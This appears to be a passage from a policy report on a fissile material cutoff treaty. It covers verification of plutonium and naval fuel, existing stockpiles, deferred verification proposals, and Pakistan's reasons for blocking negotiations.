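The participants had also outlined how to follow the plutonium into civil fuel. Inspectors would check the sealed containers as they entered a conversion plant and apply normal safeguards to the plutonium that came out. Inside the plant, the operator could mix in civil plutonium, up to 12 per cent of the weight of the weapon plutonium, so that nobody could calculate the original composition. To decide how many containers to check, the participants treated the loss of about 1 per cent of the monitored stock as strategically important. For the 34 tonnes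 that each country agreed in 2000 to dispose of, that would be 340 kg, or more than 40 significant quantities.

Some of the equipment was demonstrated at the IAEA's General Conference in 1999. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001) presented the approach at a symposium in Vienna in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*. They came from two American weapons laboratories, the IAEA and two Russian institutes, so the people responsible for protecting the secrets had helped design the information barrier. Scientists later built a prototype of the full system and demonstrated it in 2009.

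By September 2002, after about 98 meetings, the three parties had almost finished a model agreement and had largely agreed on how to start at two plutonium stores, at Mayak in Russia and Savannah River in the United States. Their experts reported that they had "found no technical problem" that would stop the IAEA from doing the job.

Neither country placed any material under the system. *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2001), written while the work was still under way, noted that the parties had made no legal commitment. The governments that began the Initiative then left office. The Bush administration withdrew support for a list of disarmament steps agreed in 2000, which included the Initiative, and Vladimir Putin's government was less keen on it than Boris Yeltsin's had been. Russia's representative on the IAEA's board tried to get permission to negotiate an agreement and failed.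 In 2002 the ministers in charge declared the project a success, closed it and left each country to make its own arrangements with the agency.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials adds two practical reasons. The United States was ready to offer intact plutonium components, known as pits, but Russia planned to melt its pits into 2 kg balls first, and Washington thought monitoring balls much less significant. Russia also wanted $2 billion from other countries to build and run the plants that would turn its plutonium into reactor fuel, and donors never pledged the full amount. The IAEA's board also reached no conclusion on how to pay for the inspections.

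The system had limits even as designed. All the technical work concerned plutonium, so it offered no tested way to check HEU components. Green lights would confirm what was in the containers a state chose to present, but not how many containers it had kept back.

### Fuel for submarines

The cutoff treaty would ban production only for weapons, so making HEU for submarine reactors would stay legal, even though some naval fuel is as suitable for bombs as the uranium in warheads. The table gives the International Panel on Fissile Materials' 2008 estimates.

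| Navy | Reactor fuel | HEU needed a year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Weapon-grade HEU | 2,000 kg |
| Russia | Believed to be mostly HEU of about 40 per cent | 1,000 kg |
| United Kingdom | Weapon-grade HEU | 200 kg |
| India | Believed to be HEU of about 40 per cent | Not estimated |
| France | Low-enriched uranium | None |
| China | Reportedly low-enriched uranium or close to it | None |

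At 25 kg per warhead, the American navy alone needs enough HEU each year for 80 warheads. But it doesn't need new production, because in 2005 the United States set aside 128 tonnes from its weapon stock for naval fuel. At the rates in the table, that would supply the American and British navies for nearly 60 years. A treaty that covered only new production might not affect American submarine fuel for decades, but it would apply immediately to any new naval HEU in Russia or India.

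Some facts about a naval reactor are more sensitive than others. An enemy would gain little from knowing the reactor's power, because a submarine's top speed rises only with the cube root of power, so 50 per cent more power makes the boat about 15 per cent faster. The design of the fuel is more sensitive, because it determines how well the reactor withstands nearby explosions and how quickly it can increase its output. Inspectors can do without the design and need to know only how much uranium is in the reactor core and how enriched it is. The United States has already published the usual enrichment of the HEU it produced for its navy (97.65 per cent).

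The panel therefore proposed keeping new naval HEU under safeguards until the navy needs it. The government would then tell the IAEA how much it was withdrawing and for which vessel. The agency could compare this with public information about the vessel's engine power and how often it refuels. It could not refuse the request, but it could warn the other parties if the amount looked implausible.

Inspectors would next check the fuel after the factory had sealed it in a canister. Uranium gives off too few neutrons for the Trilateral Initiative's method to work, so an outside source would fire neutrons into the canister and detectors would record the reactions. An information barrier could hide classified details. Inspectors would also visit the factory under managed access to make sure that no HEU was accumulating there, and might confirm that the crew had loaded the fuel into the reactor.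 Much later, they would monitor the spent fuel as it came out.

The evidence for these checks is thin. The panel had computer simulations of an imaginary core, in which about 3 per cent of the neutrons got through. It also cited an American experiment that measured the amount of uranium powder in a container to within 1 per cent, but the experimenters already knew the powder's enrichment. Neither involved a real naval core. A 1 per cent error on the American navy's yearly requirement would be 20 kg, close to one warhead's worth.

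Once the fuel is on board, inspectors might not see it again for more than 30 years. The newest American attack submarines in 2008 carried an estimated 400 kg of uranium-235, meant to last the life of the boat. Diverting fuel from a sealed reactor to make a bomb would be difficult, since refuelling has meant cutting through the hull. A state that wanted to cheat would more likely ask for more HEU than its navy needed and keep the surplus. Inspectors could not detect an overstatement of a few per cent by estimating engine power from a naval reference book, so they would rely heavily on the untested measurement at the factory gate.

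### Talks with Australia, Brazil and South Korea

Non-weapon states may also fuel submarines with enriched uranium. Article 14 of the standard comprehensive safeguards agreement lets them take material out of safeguards for non-explosive military use. The state must first agree on an arrangement with the IAEA and keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the material. But the arrangement may not involve any "approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". The current talks have to settle how much the agency can verify under those conditions.

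Australia plans to acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines with British and American help, under a partnership called AUKUS. *Agenda item 11* (2026), from the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna, reported in June that talks on Australia's Article 14 arrangement were continuing, covering how to account for the nuclear material and inspect the new facilities. Inspectors had already visited relevant sites in Australia and taken environmental samples. The partners promised that the IAEA would be able to confirm at every stage of the submarines' lives that nobody had diverted declared material.

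The two sides had still not agreed by September, when the three AUKUS partners answered Chinese objections at the IAEA's board. The Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) defended Australia's right to negotiate in confidence and rejected suggestions that the board would be bypassed. It said the finished arrangement would go to the board for "appropriate action", without specifying whether the board could reject it.

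Brazil is negotiating under Article 13 of a separate agreement that also involves Argentina and the two countries' joint inspectorate, ABACC. The IAEA (2024) recorded four meetings since its previous report in May 2023, the same month it received early information about the planned facilities. *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, from the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna, also describes the work as continuing, and Brazil appears to have no final arrangement yet. In August, Brazil's nuclear regulator and navy set up a group to license the submarine's support facilities, according to O Tempo's *ANSN e Marinha criam grupo de trabalho para licenciamento de submarino nuclear* (2026). In 2008, Brazil hoped to have the submarine ready by 2020.

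South Korea has also given formal notice that it wants Article 14 talks, the IAEA's director general told the agency's board in September, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). The country hopes to launch its first nuclear-powered submarine in the mid-2030s. 이 (2026), in *李 정부 '핵추진잠수함' 청신호?*, reports that in November the IAEA declared itself "satisfied" with South Korea's cooperation, referring to its openness so far. In 2027 the two sides will continue to work out how inspectors would verify the fuel without exposing military secrets.

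Success in Australia would show that inspectors can keep track of secret naval fuel in a country that has promised not to make nuclear fuel, enrich uranium or reprocess. The *EU Statement on Agenda Item 11* (2026) notes this commitment. Any such activity in Australia would be a warning sign, whereas Russia and India already do all three. Brazil is more like them than Australia is, because it enriches uranium and plans to make the fuel itself, although its submarine will use low-enriched uranium. Since all these talks are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether secrecy about the fuel is slowing them.

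### A technical barrier or a political choice?

The end of the Trilateral Initiative suggests that governments can cite secrecy to justify a political choice. American experts helped write a report that found no technical obstacle to monitoring secret plutonium. Less than two years later, the same administration that had let the project lapse rejected inspections for the cutoff treaty, and it later cited secrecy as one of its reasons. This evidence is not conclusive, because monitoring declared containers in a store is easier than searching a weapons site for undeclared production.

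Governments also disagree about what needs protecting. Russia treated the isotopic composition of its plutonium as secret even after melting the pits, while the United States publishes the enrichment of its naval HEU. Within the American government, the Department of Energy was spending about $10 million to prepare for the managed visits that the Department of Defense refused. The Defense Department's sites may well be harder to open, because all their nuclear work involves warheads and naval vessels. Still, the five weapon states have accepted that chemical weapons inspectors may demand entry to their most sensitive sites, and Russia and the United States agreed under the START treaty to let each other count the warheads on their missiles.

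Yet secrecy rules out some of the inspectors' best tools, especially swipe samples at weapons plants. Wall gauges and Geiger counters are cruder and work only if inspectors are in the right building. For HEU in warhead components or submarine cores, nobody has demonstrated a complete system like the one for plutonium.

The objection that inspectors would learn classified designs is therefore weak at centrifuge plants, where they have worked under agreed limits for decades, but considerably stronger for naval fuel. The naval difficulty arises partly because American engineers chose weapon-grade uranium to build reactors that rarely or never need refuelling. France runs its submarines on low-enriched uranium, so inspectors there would have no weapon-usable uranium to follow into a secret reactor.

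## Should the treaty cover fissile material that already exists?

Inspectors at enrichment and reprocessing plants would see only what those plants make after the treaty takes effect. The nuclear-armed states already hold enough fissile material for tens of thousands of warheads. The Shannon mandate lets delegations raise the issue of these stocks but does not require the treaty to cover them.

### How much there is

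Podvig estimated that the world had about 1,245 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU) and 560 tonnes of separated plutonium in 2023. About 1,100 tonnes of the HEU and 140 tonnes of the plutonium were in weapons or available for them. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives the same rounded totals for weapons at the start of 2025. The table's figures are in tonnes.

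| State | HEU, total | HEU for weapons | Plutonium, total | Plutonium for weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 680 | 672 ± 120 | 193 | 88 ± 8 |
| United States | 476 | 361 | 87.8 | 38.4 |
| United Kingdom | 23 | 22 | 120 | 3.2 |
| France | 29 | 25 ± 6 | 105 | 6 ± 1 |
| China | 14 | 14 ± 3 | 3 | 2.9 ± 0.6 |
| India | 6 | None | 12 | 0.73 ± 0.17 |
| Pakistan | 6 | 5.5 ± 1.6 | 0.62 | 0.62 ± 0.21 |
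| Israel | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.87 ± 0.1 |
| North Korea | Uncertain (0.3–1.9) | Uncertain | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Non-weapon states | More than 4 | None | 44.4 (Japan) | None |
| World | 1,240 | 1,100 | 565 | 140 |

Russia and the United States own about nine tenths of the plutonium for weapons and a slightly larger share of the highly enriched uranium (HEU). The estimate for Russian HEU could be wrong by 120 tonnes in either direction, which is more than the combined weapon HEU of all states other than Russia and the United States.

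The difference between total stocks and stocks available for weapons depends largely on promises. IPFM counts material as unavailable for weapons if it was made outside a weapons programme or if its owner has pledged not to use it in weapons. Inspectors or foreign monitors cover only about 160 of the 425 tonnes of plutonium in this category. The United States has declared 49.4 tonnes of its plutonium surplus to military needs, but most of that is still weapon components.

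### A ceiling on every arsenal

The main argument for banning only future production is that such a ban would cap the growth of arsenals. It could also bring inspectors into production plants in states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Podvig, supporters add that a treaty requiring disarmament would be harder to negotiate. Governments could agree on reductions separately, perhaps in a better political climate that the ban had helped create.

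The cap would be much tighter for some states than for others. American officials once estimated that 68 tonnes of Russian and American plutonium would make about 17,000 weapons, the news site SpaceWar reports. That is 4 kg each, half the IAEA's significant quantity. The table uses the 4 kg figure to show how many warheads four states could make without producing more plutonium.

| State | Plutonium for weapons | Warheads at 4 kg each | Size of the arsenal |
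|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 88 tonnes | 22,000 | About 4,400 in January 2026 |
| France | 6 tonnes | 1,500 | Fewer than 300, as announced in 2008 |
| United Kingdom | 3.2 tonnes | 800 | At most 260, under a limit set in 2021 |
| China | 2.9 tonnes | 725 | About 620 in January 2026 |

On this measure, a ban on future production would soon constrain China but let the other three expand their arsenals considerably. China's limit could be between 575 and 875 warheads, because the size of its stock is uncertain. The calculation is rough and ignores HEU, which modern warheads also use. One analysis puts France's weapon-grade HEU at only 6 to 10 tonnes, so France might run short of HEU well before plutonium.

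A production ban would not prevent the increase in French warheads that President Emmanuel Macron ordered in March 2026. According to the Atlantic Council's *What Macron's changes to French nuclear policy mean for European security*, France has enough reserve material to add warheads, but its decision to stop production in 1996 limits any large expansion. The ban would make that self-imposed limit legally binding.

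### What Egypt and Cuba object to

Egypt and Cuba want the treaty to cover existing stocks. On 3 November 2025, both explained their votes on a decision to keep the treaty on the General Assembly's agenda. Cuba's delegate said, "We do not aspire to have another selective non-proliferation treaty," according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Cuba abstained, arguing that a ban on production alone would leave stocks uncontrolled and unverified, and that their owners could keep using them to develop and modernise their arsenals.

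Egypt voted in favour but said that a credible treaty "must encompass existing stockpiles". Its delegate called for "a fissile material treaty and not a fissile material cut off treaty".

Four months later, France did what Cuba had described. IPFM's *France can use its existing stock of fissile materials to produce new nuclear warheads* (2026) quotes the armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, as saying that France had kept the uranium and plutonium from warheads dismantled after the Cold War. She said this stock was entirely sufficient for the new warheads.

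A ban on only new production would also preserve existing inequalities between stockpiles. Russia would keep about 140 times as much weapon plutonium as Pakistan, whose objections to such imbalances have helped block the talks.

Some non-weapon states also fear that a cutoff treaty without obligations on existing stocks would again leave them with little bargaining power over disarmament. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, non-weapon states gave up nuclear weapons, while the five weapon states promised to pursue disarmament. That treaty gives non-weapon states few ways to influence how the promise is kept.

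States that want the treaty to cover existing stocks may not have much leverage to lose. The largest reductions so far came from decisions Moscow and Washington made after the Cold War. Russia converted about 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from weapons into reactor fuel under an agreement with the United States. The United States eliminated about 163 tonnes of its own or converted it to other uses. There have been no comparable reductions as a result of the three-decade deadlock over the cutoff treaty.

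The stronger argument for including stocks is that the treaty could create obligations where none exist, since the disarmament promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not bind India, Israel or Pakistan. Podvig suggests that a cutoff treaty could ban only future production but also commit its parties to eventually eliminating all their weapon material. Such a promise would be hard to enforce, but it could be more specific than the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, especially if the new treaty also set up a system for disposing of the material.

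### Four ways to deal with old material

Governments could also choose a middle course between ignoring existing stocks and eliminating them. The table lists four approaches that Podvig discusses, which a treaty could combine.

| Approach | What the state promises | What inspectors could check | Who decides the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary excess | To give up material it says it no longer needs | Whether it disposes of what it offered, but not how much it kept | The owner |
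| Disarmament material | To eliminate material from weapons cut under another agreement | Whether it eliminates the agreed amount | The parties to the other agreement |
| Declaration | To say how much it holds | Civil material straight away; material in weapons only later | Nobody, because no reduction is required |
| Required reduction | To eliminate a fixed share, or everything | What it eliminates; what remains only if it has made a verified declaration | The treaty's negotiators |

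Letting states voluntarily declare material excess to their military needs has by far the best record, since it accounts for both the Russian and the American reductions in highly enriched uranium. It is also politically easy, because a state need not reveal how much it is keeping. However, the state decides what counts as excess and may later change its mind.

Some governments have put existing surplus military material under safeguards. The United States placed about 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium under IAEA safeguards in 1994, then withdrew it and added it to the navy's fuel reserve, according to Podvig and Rodgers's *Deferred Verification* (UN Institute for Disarmament Research, 2017). Britain placed 4.4 tonnes of military plutonium under Euratom safeguards. It has since left the European Union, and Kristensen and Korda now list all its civil plutonium as unsafeguarded.

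For *disarmament material*, a separate agreement would cut the number of weapons and require the parties to eliminate the fissile material inside them, or an equivalent amount. The cutoff treaty would supply the inspectors and procedures, so governments would not have to negotiate a new disposal system each time. This approach depends on governments agreeing to cut weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Both countries are still dismantling retired warheads, though apparently fewer each year.

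Non-weapon states would gain the most from required reductions, but negotiators would need a formula for how much each state gives up. If every state gave up half its weapon plutonium, Russia would keep 44 tonnes and Pakistan about 0.3 tonnes, so the ratio between them would not change. If the treaty instead set a common ceiling of 3 tonnes, Russia would have to give up 85 tonnes and Pakistan nothing. A formula based on military need would require figures for each state's warheads, the material in each warhead and the necessary reserves. Podvig finds it difficult to imagine an acceptable mechanism for deciding how much each government must give up. Complete elimination would make a formula unnecessary, but no nuclear-armed state is close to accepting it.

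Podvig concludes that disposal would work in much the same way whether or not the treaty formally covered stocks, unless it required complete elimination by a set date. Either way, states would offer material voluntarily or release it under other agreements. If that is right, Egypt and Cuba would gain less from having the word "stocks" in the treaty's title than from requirements that states declare what they hold and never return surrendered material to weapons.

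### The failed plutonium agreement

The Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement, which Russia and the United States signed in 2000, shows why the second duty matters. As amended in 2010, it committed each country to eliminate 34 tonnes of plutonium that it no longer needed for defence.

The Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement between Russia and the United States never legally took effect. According to IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025), Russia's president signed a ratification law in 2011, but the government never published it on the official portal, which was necessary for it to enter into force. Russia suspended its participation in October 2016, citing "unfriendly actions" by the United States, but IPFM attributes the suspension largely to a dispute over how to dispose of the plutonium. Without Russia's agreement,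 the United States had switched from making the plutonium into reactor fuel to diluting and burying it. In October 2025, Vladimir Putin signed a law withdrawing from the agreement.

Putin's 2016 decree suspending the agreement also barred any military use of the plutonium, and analysts disagree about whether that bar still applies. IPFM thinks it does, because the 2025 law neither revokes nor mentions the decree. Kristensen and Korda say the law may have renounced Russia's pledge, and that the future status of 25 tonnes of weapon plutonium stored at Mayak is uncertain. Even if the bar still applies, a new decree could lift it.

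The United States has also changed course again. In May 2025, an executive order ended the dilution programme, which had sent its first plutonium to an underground repository in 2022. The government then offered 19.7 tonnes of surplus plutonium to companies developing reactors. By June 2026 it was negotiating with five of them, according to IPFM's *US Department of Energy in negotiations with five companies over surplus plutonium* (2026).

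Burning plutonium in civil reactors would still keep it out of American warheads. But Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, warned that the US plan to do this could encourage states without nuclear weapons to develop technology useful for making them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Selects Companies for Controversial Plutonium Transfer*.

Neither government has announced that it will put this plutonium back into weapons, and Russia, at least, has far more plutonium than its present arsenal needs. But after 25 years, most of the 68 tonnes still exists, and no international inspector is responsible for making sure it stays out of warheads.

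### How old stocks can hide new production

Leaving stocks out of the treaty would also make the production ban harder to verify. Suppose a state keeps 3 tonnes of plutonium in a store that inspectors may not enter, then secretly makes 50 kg a year for ten years and adds it to the store, bringing the total to 3.5 tonnes. Even a full count would reveal the violation only if the state had declared the original 3 tonnes.

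Inspectors at declared plants might catch a state making plutonium. If they missed it, a declared stock would give them a second chance to detect it.

But that chance depends on the accuracy of the opening figure. The United States and Britain, the only nuclear-armed states to have published their total holdings, both found that their records did not match their measured stocks. American records showed 2.4 tonnes more plutonium than the measured stock of 95.4 tonnes, a gap of 300 significant quantities. Britain, by contrast, found about 0.2 tonnes more HEU than its records implied.

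Such gaps are not evidence of theft or secret bombs. In an earlier account, the United States traced 68 per cent of its plutonium discrepancy to the years before the late 1960s, when record-keeping was poorer. It also corrected its figure for total HEU production from 994 to 1,045 tonnes, because the first figure came from management reports instead of detailed accounts. Other nuclear-armed states would probably find discrepancies at least as large.

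### Transfers between allies

A state can also add to its stock by getting material from an ally. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not prevent such transfers among the five nuclear-weapon states, and states outside that treaty are free to supply anyone.

A ban that covered only production would still allow transfers of existing material, which matters because stocks are so uneven. About 2 per cent of Russia's highly enriched uranium for weapons would double China's stock, and a little over 3 per cent of Russia's weapon plutonium would double China's plutonium. There is no sign that Russia plans such a transfer, but it would undo the cap on Chinese warheads without breaking the ban.

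Known military transfers have mostly been between the United States and Britain. Their 1958 defence agreement rules out transfers of complete nuclear weapons but apparently allows transfers of material for making them. Podvig reports that shipments seem to be continuing, in amounts that neither government has disclosed. The material may be for submarine reactors or research. Britain has enough domestically produced HEU for its current warheads, which contain an estimated 2.5 tonnes in total. The United States also sent France about half a tonne of HEU for a prototype naval reactor.

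Civil trade raises a milder version of the problem. For example, Russia supplies fuel for China's breeder reactors on the condition that China not use it for military purposes, but does not require China to let international inspectors check.

A cutoff treaty could ban transfers of fissile material for weapons. Podvig acknowledges that inspectors could hardly verify such a ban without access to military stocks, though the ban would at least establish a norm. Transfers for submarine fuel would be easier to monitor, because the treaty would already need a way to track newly produced naval HEU. Checks on the supplier could also help the IAEA when a non-weapon state receives naval fuel, since the agency would know how much had been sent.

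### Deferred verification

Podvig and Rodgers propose a way to verify declarations of existing stocks without opening any warheads. Governments probably know how much fissile material is in each of their weapons, perhaps to the gram. They are much less sure about the amounts in old pipes and waste tanks, and about their production records. The proposal therefore lets a state keep its weapons closed to inspectors if it declares exactly how much material the weapons contain.

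1. The state divides its nuclear complex into two parts. The *closed segment* contains its warheads, warhead components and other classified material. Everything else belongs to the *open segment*, including civil material, waste and every plant that could make fissile material.
2. It declares a precise total for the closed segment and its best estimate for the open one. It may later correct the open figure as inspectors and officials learn more.
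3. From then on, nothing may enter the closed segment. All newly produced material stays in the open segment under inspection. The state may still use what is already in the closed segment to build or replace weapons.
4. Inspectors measure material in the open segment, study production records and look for undeclared plants. They can also use "nuclear archaeology", which means taking physical measurements at old plants to estimate past production. At some reactors, for example, they could examine the graphite.
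5. When the state takes material out of the closed segment for disposal or civil use, it first removes any secret features, such as the shape of a warhead part. Inspectors then measure the material and subtract it from the declared total.
6. Once the state has removed everything, the measured amounts should add up to the original declaration. Inspectors enter the empty closed segment to confirm that nothing is left.

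The inspectors never have to identify a warhead or watch anyone take one apart, so they don't need the information barriers designed for the Trilateral Initiative. The state can also hide the composition of its weapon plutonium by putting other plutonium in the closed segment and mixing the two before disposal.

Inspectors could find discrepancies before the end. Suppose a state's records and old reactors indicate that it has made 12 tonnes of plutonium. It used 1 tonne in nuclear tests or lost it in waste, and inspectors find 5 tonnes in the open segment. The closed segment should therefore contain 6 tonnes. If the state has declared only 5 tonnes there, 1 tonne is unaccounted for.

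Smaller lies would be harder to spot. The gap in the American accounts was about 2.5 per cent of the measured stock. A similar error in this state's production figure would be 300 kg. The state could leave 200 kg out of its declaration, enough for 50 warheads at 4 kg each, and the difference might look like poor bookkeeping.

The arrangement might also deter secret transfers. If one state sent plutonium from its closed segment to another's, the sender would eventually have less than it had declared and the recipient more. Each would have to hide the difference for as long as its declaration remained in force.

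### The limits of waiting

Podvig and Rodgers accept that a state might understate its closed stock, but doubt that it would gain much, because inspectors would eventually open the closed segment and find the surplus. That reasoning is convincing only for a state that intends to disarm. A state that expects to keep nuclear weapons for another century could hold a hidden reserve throughout, because inspectors would never get to open the closed segment.

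In a paper also called *Deferred Verification*, Tamara Patton and Alexander Glaser examine how a state might conceal such a reserve. They propose a process with three phases. States would first make their declarations, inspectors would then check the declarations for accuracy, and finally all the secret material would move into the open segment.

Even the open segment could take decades to check. South Africa had made about 990 kg of HEU and had already dismantled its weapons when it accepted comprehensive safeguards in 1991. It opened its facilities and records to the IAEA, which found in 1993 that they were consistent with the declared amount. It took the agency until 2010 to reach its broader conclusion that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Russia's weapon HEU is nearly 700 times the amount South Africa produced.

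Inspectors can never check some losses. Nobody can measure plutonium that a state has detonated in a nuclear test. The United States records how much plutonium it has buried at its repository in New Mexico to the nearest gram, but inspectors can't verify those figures once the containers are underground. A state that wanted to hide material could exaggerate such losses if its other records were consistent with the false figures.

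The rule against adding to the closed segment would also give each state a strong incentive to put as much material there as possible before making its declaration. Podvig and Rodgers reply that this would hardly be worse than the present, when almost all the nuclear-armed states' material is already closed to inspectors. That is true of most military material, but a treaty would need to stop governments from moving civilian plutonium into the closed segment just before the deadline. Russia alone has declared 66 tonnes of civilian plutonium.

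Submarine fuel causes another difficulty. HEU for naval reactors must meet exact specifications, so the owner cannot disguise it by mixing in other uranium before inspectors measure it. Podvig and Rodgers would apply to it whatever procedures the treaty adopts for newly made naval fuel, but nobody has yet tested such procedures on a real reactor core.

Despite these weaknesses, the proposal answers the claim that the treaty cannot cover existing stocks because warheads are secret. A government could declare one total for its closed segment without revealing how many warheads it has or what is in each. The United States has already published a combined figure of 67.7 tonnes for the plutonium in its active weapons and in the retired weapons and components at its Pantex plant in Texas.

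Podvig and Rodgers suggest that the United States could now make that figure more precise, and that Britain could do the same for its 3.2 tonnes of weapon plutonium. Russia, which has never declared its stocks, could publish the exact amount of HEU it converted into reactor fuel. None of this would require a treaty. But governments have been becoming more secretive. Britain announced in 2021 that it would stop publishing the size of its nuclear stockpile, and Macron did the same for France in the speech where he ordered more warheads, according to *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation* (Flatoff, 2026).

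## Why does Pakistan refuse to start negotiations?

Egypt and Cuba argue in speeches and explanations of vote that the treaty should cover existing stocks of fissile material. Pakistan makes the same demand and backs it by blocking negotiations in the Conference on Disarmament, where one member's refusal can prevent them. Yet Pakistan once accepted the Shannon mandate, and in 2009 it joined a decision to negotiate on that basis.

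### How acceptance became refusal

In *Fissile Material Treaty*, Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram (1998), welcomed talks based on Shannon's report when the Conference set up its negotiating committee in August 1998. But he would not accept the name "cut-off" treaty, which implied a halt to future production only. India had just declared itself a nuclear weapon state, and Akram presumed that India would turn its large stocks into weapons. He said Pakistan could not "agree to freeze inequality". Pakistan was then willing to argue about stocks inside the negotiations, as Shannon's report allowed.

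The committee achieved nothing, and the next opportunity for negotiations came in May 2009. Pakistan announced its support for a draft plan of work, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Contemplating the proposed programme of work*, and the Conference adopted the plan on 29 May. Under the Conference on Disarmament's *Decision for the establishment of a Programme of Work* (CD/1864, 2009), one working group would negotiate a production ban based on the Shannon mandate. Three other groups would only discuss nuclear disarmament, an arms race in space, and assurances to non-nuclear states that nobody would attack them with nuclear weapons. The journal Disarmament Diplomacy reported that delegates greeted the decision with applause and champagne.

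When Pakistan joined the consensus, it said the treaty would have to cover verification and stocks because nuclear agreements in its neighbourhood lacked adequate safeguards (Reaching Critical Will's *CD adopts a programme of work*). In June it warned that a treaty that would "freeze the asymmetries" would undermine its security (UN Geneva, 2009).

CD/1864 did not name the chairs of the working groups or set a timetable. Both required a second consensus decision, and Pakistan would not agree to one. Reaching Critical Will's *Principles for progress* records Pakistan's argument that no chair should come from the five nuclear-weapon states, from states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or from countries in a military alliance or under nuclear protection. Pakistan also wanted the chairs to rotate and opposed carrying the programme over into 2010. In August the Conference's Australian president,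 Caroline Millar, believed that she had met every delegation's concerns and asked whether anyone objected. Pakistan objected, and the Conference postponed the decision (UN Geneva, 2009).

By the end of the month, Pakistan had accepted most of the proposed amendments but wanted one more sentence, in which the Conference would promise "balanced outcomes in the consideration of all agenda items", particularly the four main subjects. UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Continues Efforts to Reach Consensus* (2009) shows that some countries sympathized with Pakistan. Iran thought the sentence was uncontroversial, and China thought a solution was close.

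But the sentence promising balance could have mattered a good deal, because the Conference had agreed to negotiate on one subject and only discuss the other three. A state could later have cited it to delay the cutoff treaty until disarmament talks caught up. Zamir Akram, by then Pakistan's ambassador, denied that the demand linked the treaty to extraneous issues. He said Pakistan had joined the May consensus in good faith, despite difficulties with the text, because it expected progress on all four subjects.

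The Conference never agreed on the second decision, and CD/1864 covered only the 2009 session. Japan said the Conference could not carry out its own consensus decision, and Britain complained that the obstruction was over a practical matter, not policy (UN Geneva, 2009).

Pakistan's later objections have been about policy. In June 2014, Zamir Akram told the Conference that Pakistan would not join a consensus to start talks unless the mandate included existing stocks "without any ambiguity", so the right to raise the subject was no longer enough for Pakistan. Pakistan also stayed out of the United Nations expert group that met in 2014 and 2015 and the preparatory group that followed, although it said it was ready to consider a treaty covering past production (Pakistan's statement on nuclear weapons).

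In late 2025, the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on a resolution that included a paragraph urging the Conference to adopt a programme of work, bearing in mind the one from 2009. Similar wording had appeared every year since 2011, and Pakistan had accepted it while recording reservations. This time Pakistan voted against the paragraph but for the resolution as a whole. In its explanation of vote, it called a treaty that only stops future production a "non-starter" and said the Shannon mandate "has outlived its utility".

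Nothing since then suggests that Pakistan has changed its position. It took over the Conference's rotating presidency in August 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan assumes presidency of the United Nations Conference on Disarmament* (2026). In October, according to Sputnik Arabic (2026), Pakistan again complained that discriminatory exemptions and selective safeguards were undermining non-proliferation in South Asia.

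### What Pakistan says about India

Pakistan's main argument is that a production ban would leave it permanently behind India. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Pakistan outlines scope for FMCT* (2014) explains that Pakistan is particularly worried about plutonium that India has separated from the spent fuel of power reactors outside international inspection. India also has a large stock of spent fuel from these reactors that it has not yet reprocessed.

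Pakistan argues that other governments have made the imbalance worse. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control most nuclear exports, had for decades restricted trade with India and Pakistan because neither would open its whole nuclear industry to inspection. In 2008 the group exempted India but not Pakistan. India agreed to put more of its civil reactors under IAEA safeguards, and it may use imported uranium only in inspected facilities. But each tonne it imports can free a tonne of its own uranium for uninspected reactors. India can therefore make more plutonium outside inspection without breaking any promise to its suppliers.

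In October 2024 Pakistan's deputy ambassador to the United Nations, Usman Jadoon, said that supporters of the treaty should begin by ending nuclear cooperation with India, which he described as on the path to a "major breakout" in production. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan rejects fissile material ban* (2024) also reports that he accused countries with more material than they need of promoting "cost-free proposals". A year later Jadoon raised India's unsafeguarded stockpiles again, according to the Associated Press of Pakistan's *Non-proliferation regime undermined by discriminatory waivers amid growing nuclear dangers*.

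The charge that a production ban would demand little of some nuclear-armed states has some merit, since it would not stop France's planned increase in warheads. Before France announced the increase, Pakistan had already argued that states observing production moratoria can still enlarge their arsenals.

The exemption explains Pakistan's reversal in 2009 less well. The suppliers granted it months before Pakistan joined the consensus on CD/1864, so Pakistan already knew about it when it agreed to negotiate. Pakistan may have expected to repair the damage during the talks and then lost confidence that it could, but the public record doesn't settle this.

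### Who has more?

Podvig estimates that in 2023 Pakistan had about 0.5 tonnes of plutonium, all available for weapons, and could add up to 40 kg a year. India had about 10 tonnes of separated plutonium, but Podvig counts only 0.7 tonnes as available for weapons. At 40 kg a year, Pakistan would need five years to reach 0.7 tonnes and almost 240 years to reach 10 tonnes.

The two answers are even further apart on the estimates for the start of 2025. Pakistan has 0.62 tonnes, while India has 0.73 tonnes for weapons and 12 tonnes in total. Pakistan would need less than three years to match India's weapons stock and about 285 years to match its total stock. These calculations assume that India's stock stays constant, but India is also producing more.

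The table sets the panel's 2014 figures beside the newer estimates, in tonnes.

| Material | 2014 | Start of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan: plutonium for weapons | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| India: plutonium for weapons | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| India: reactor-grade plutonium | About 5 | About 11 |
| Pakistan: HEU for weapons | 3.1 | 5.5 |

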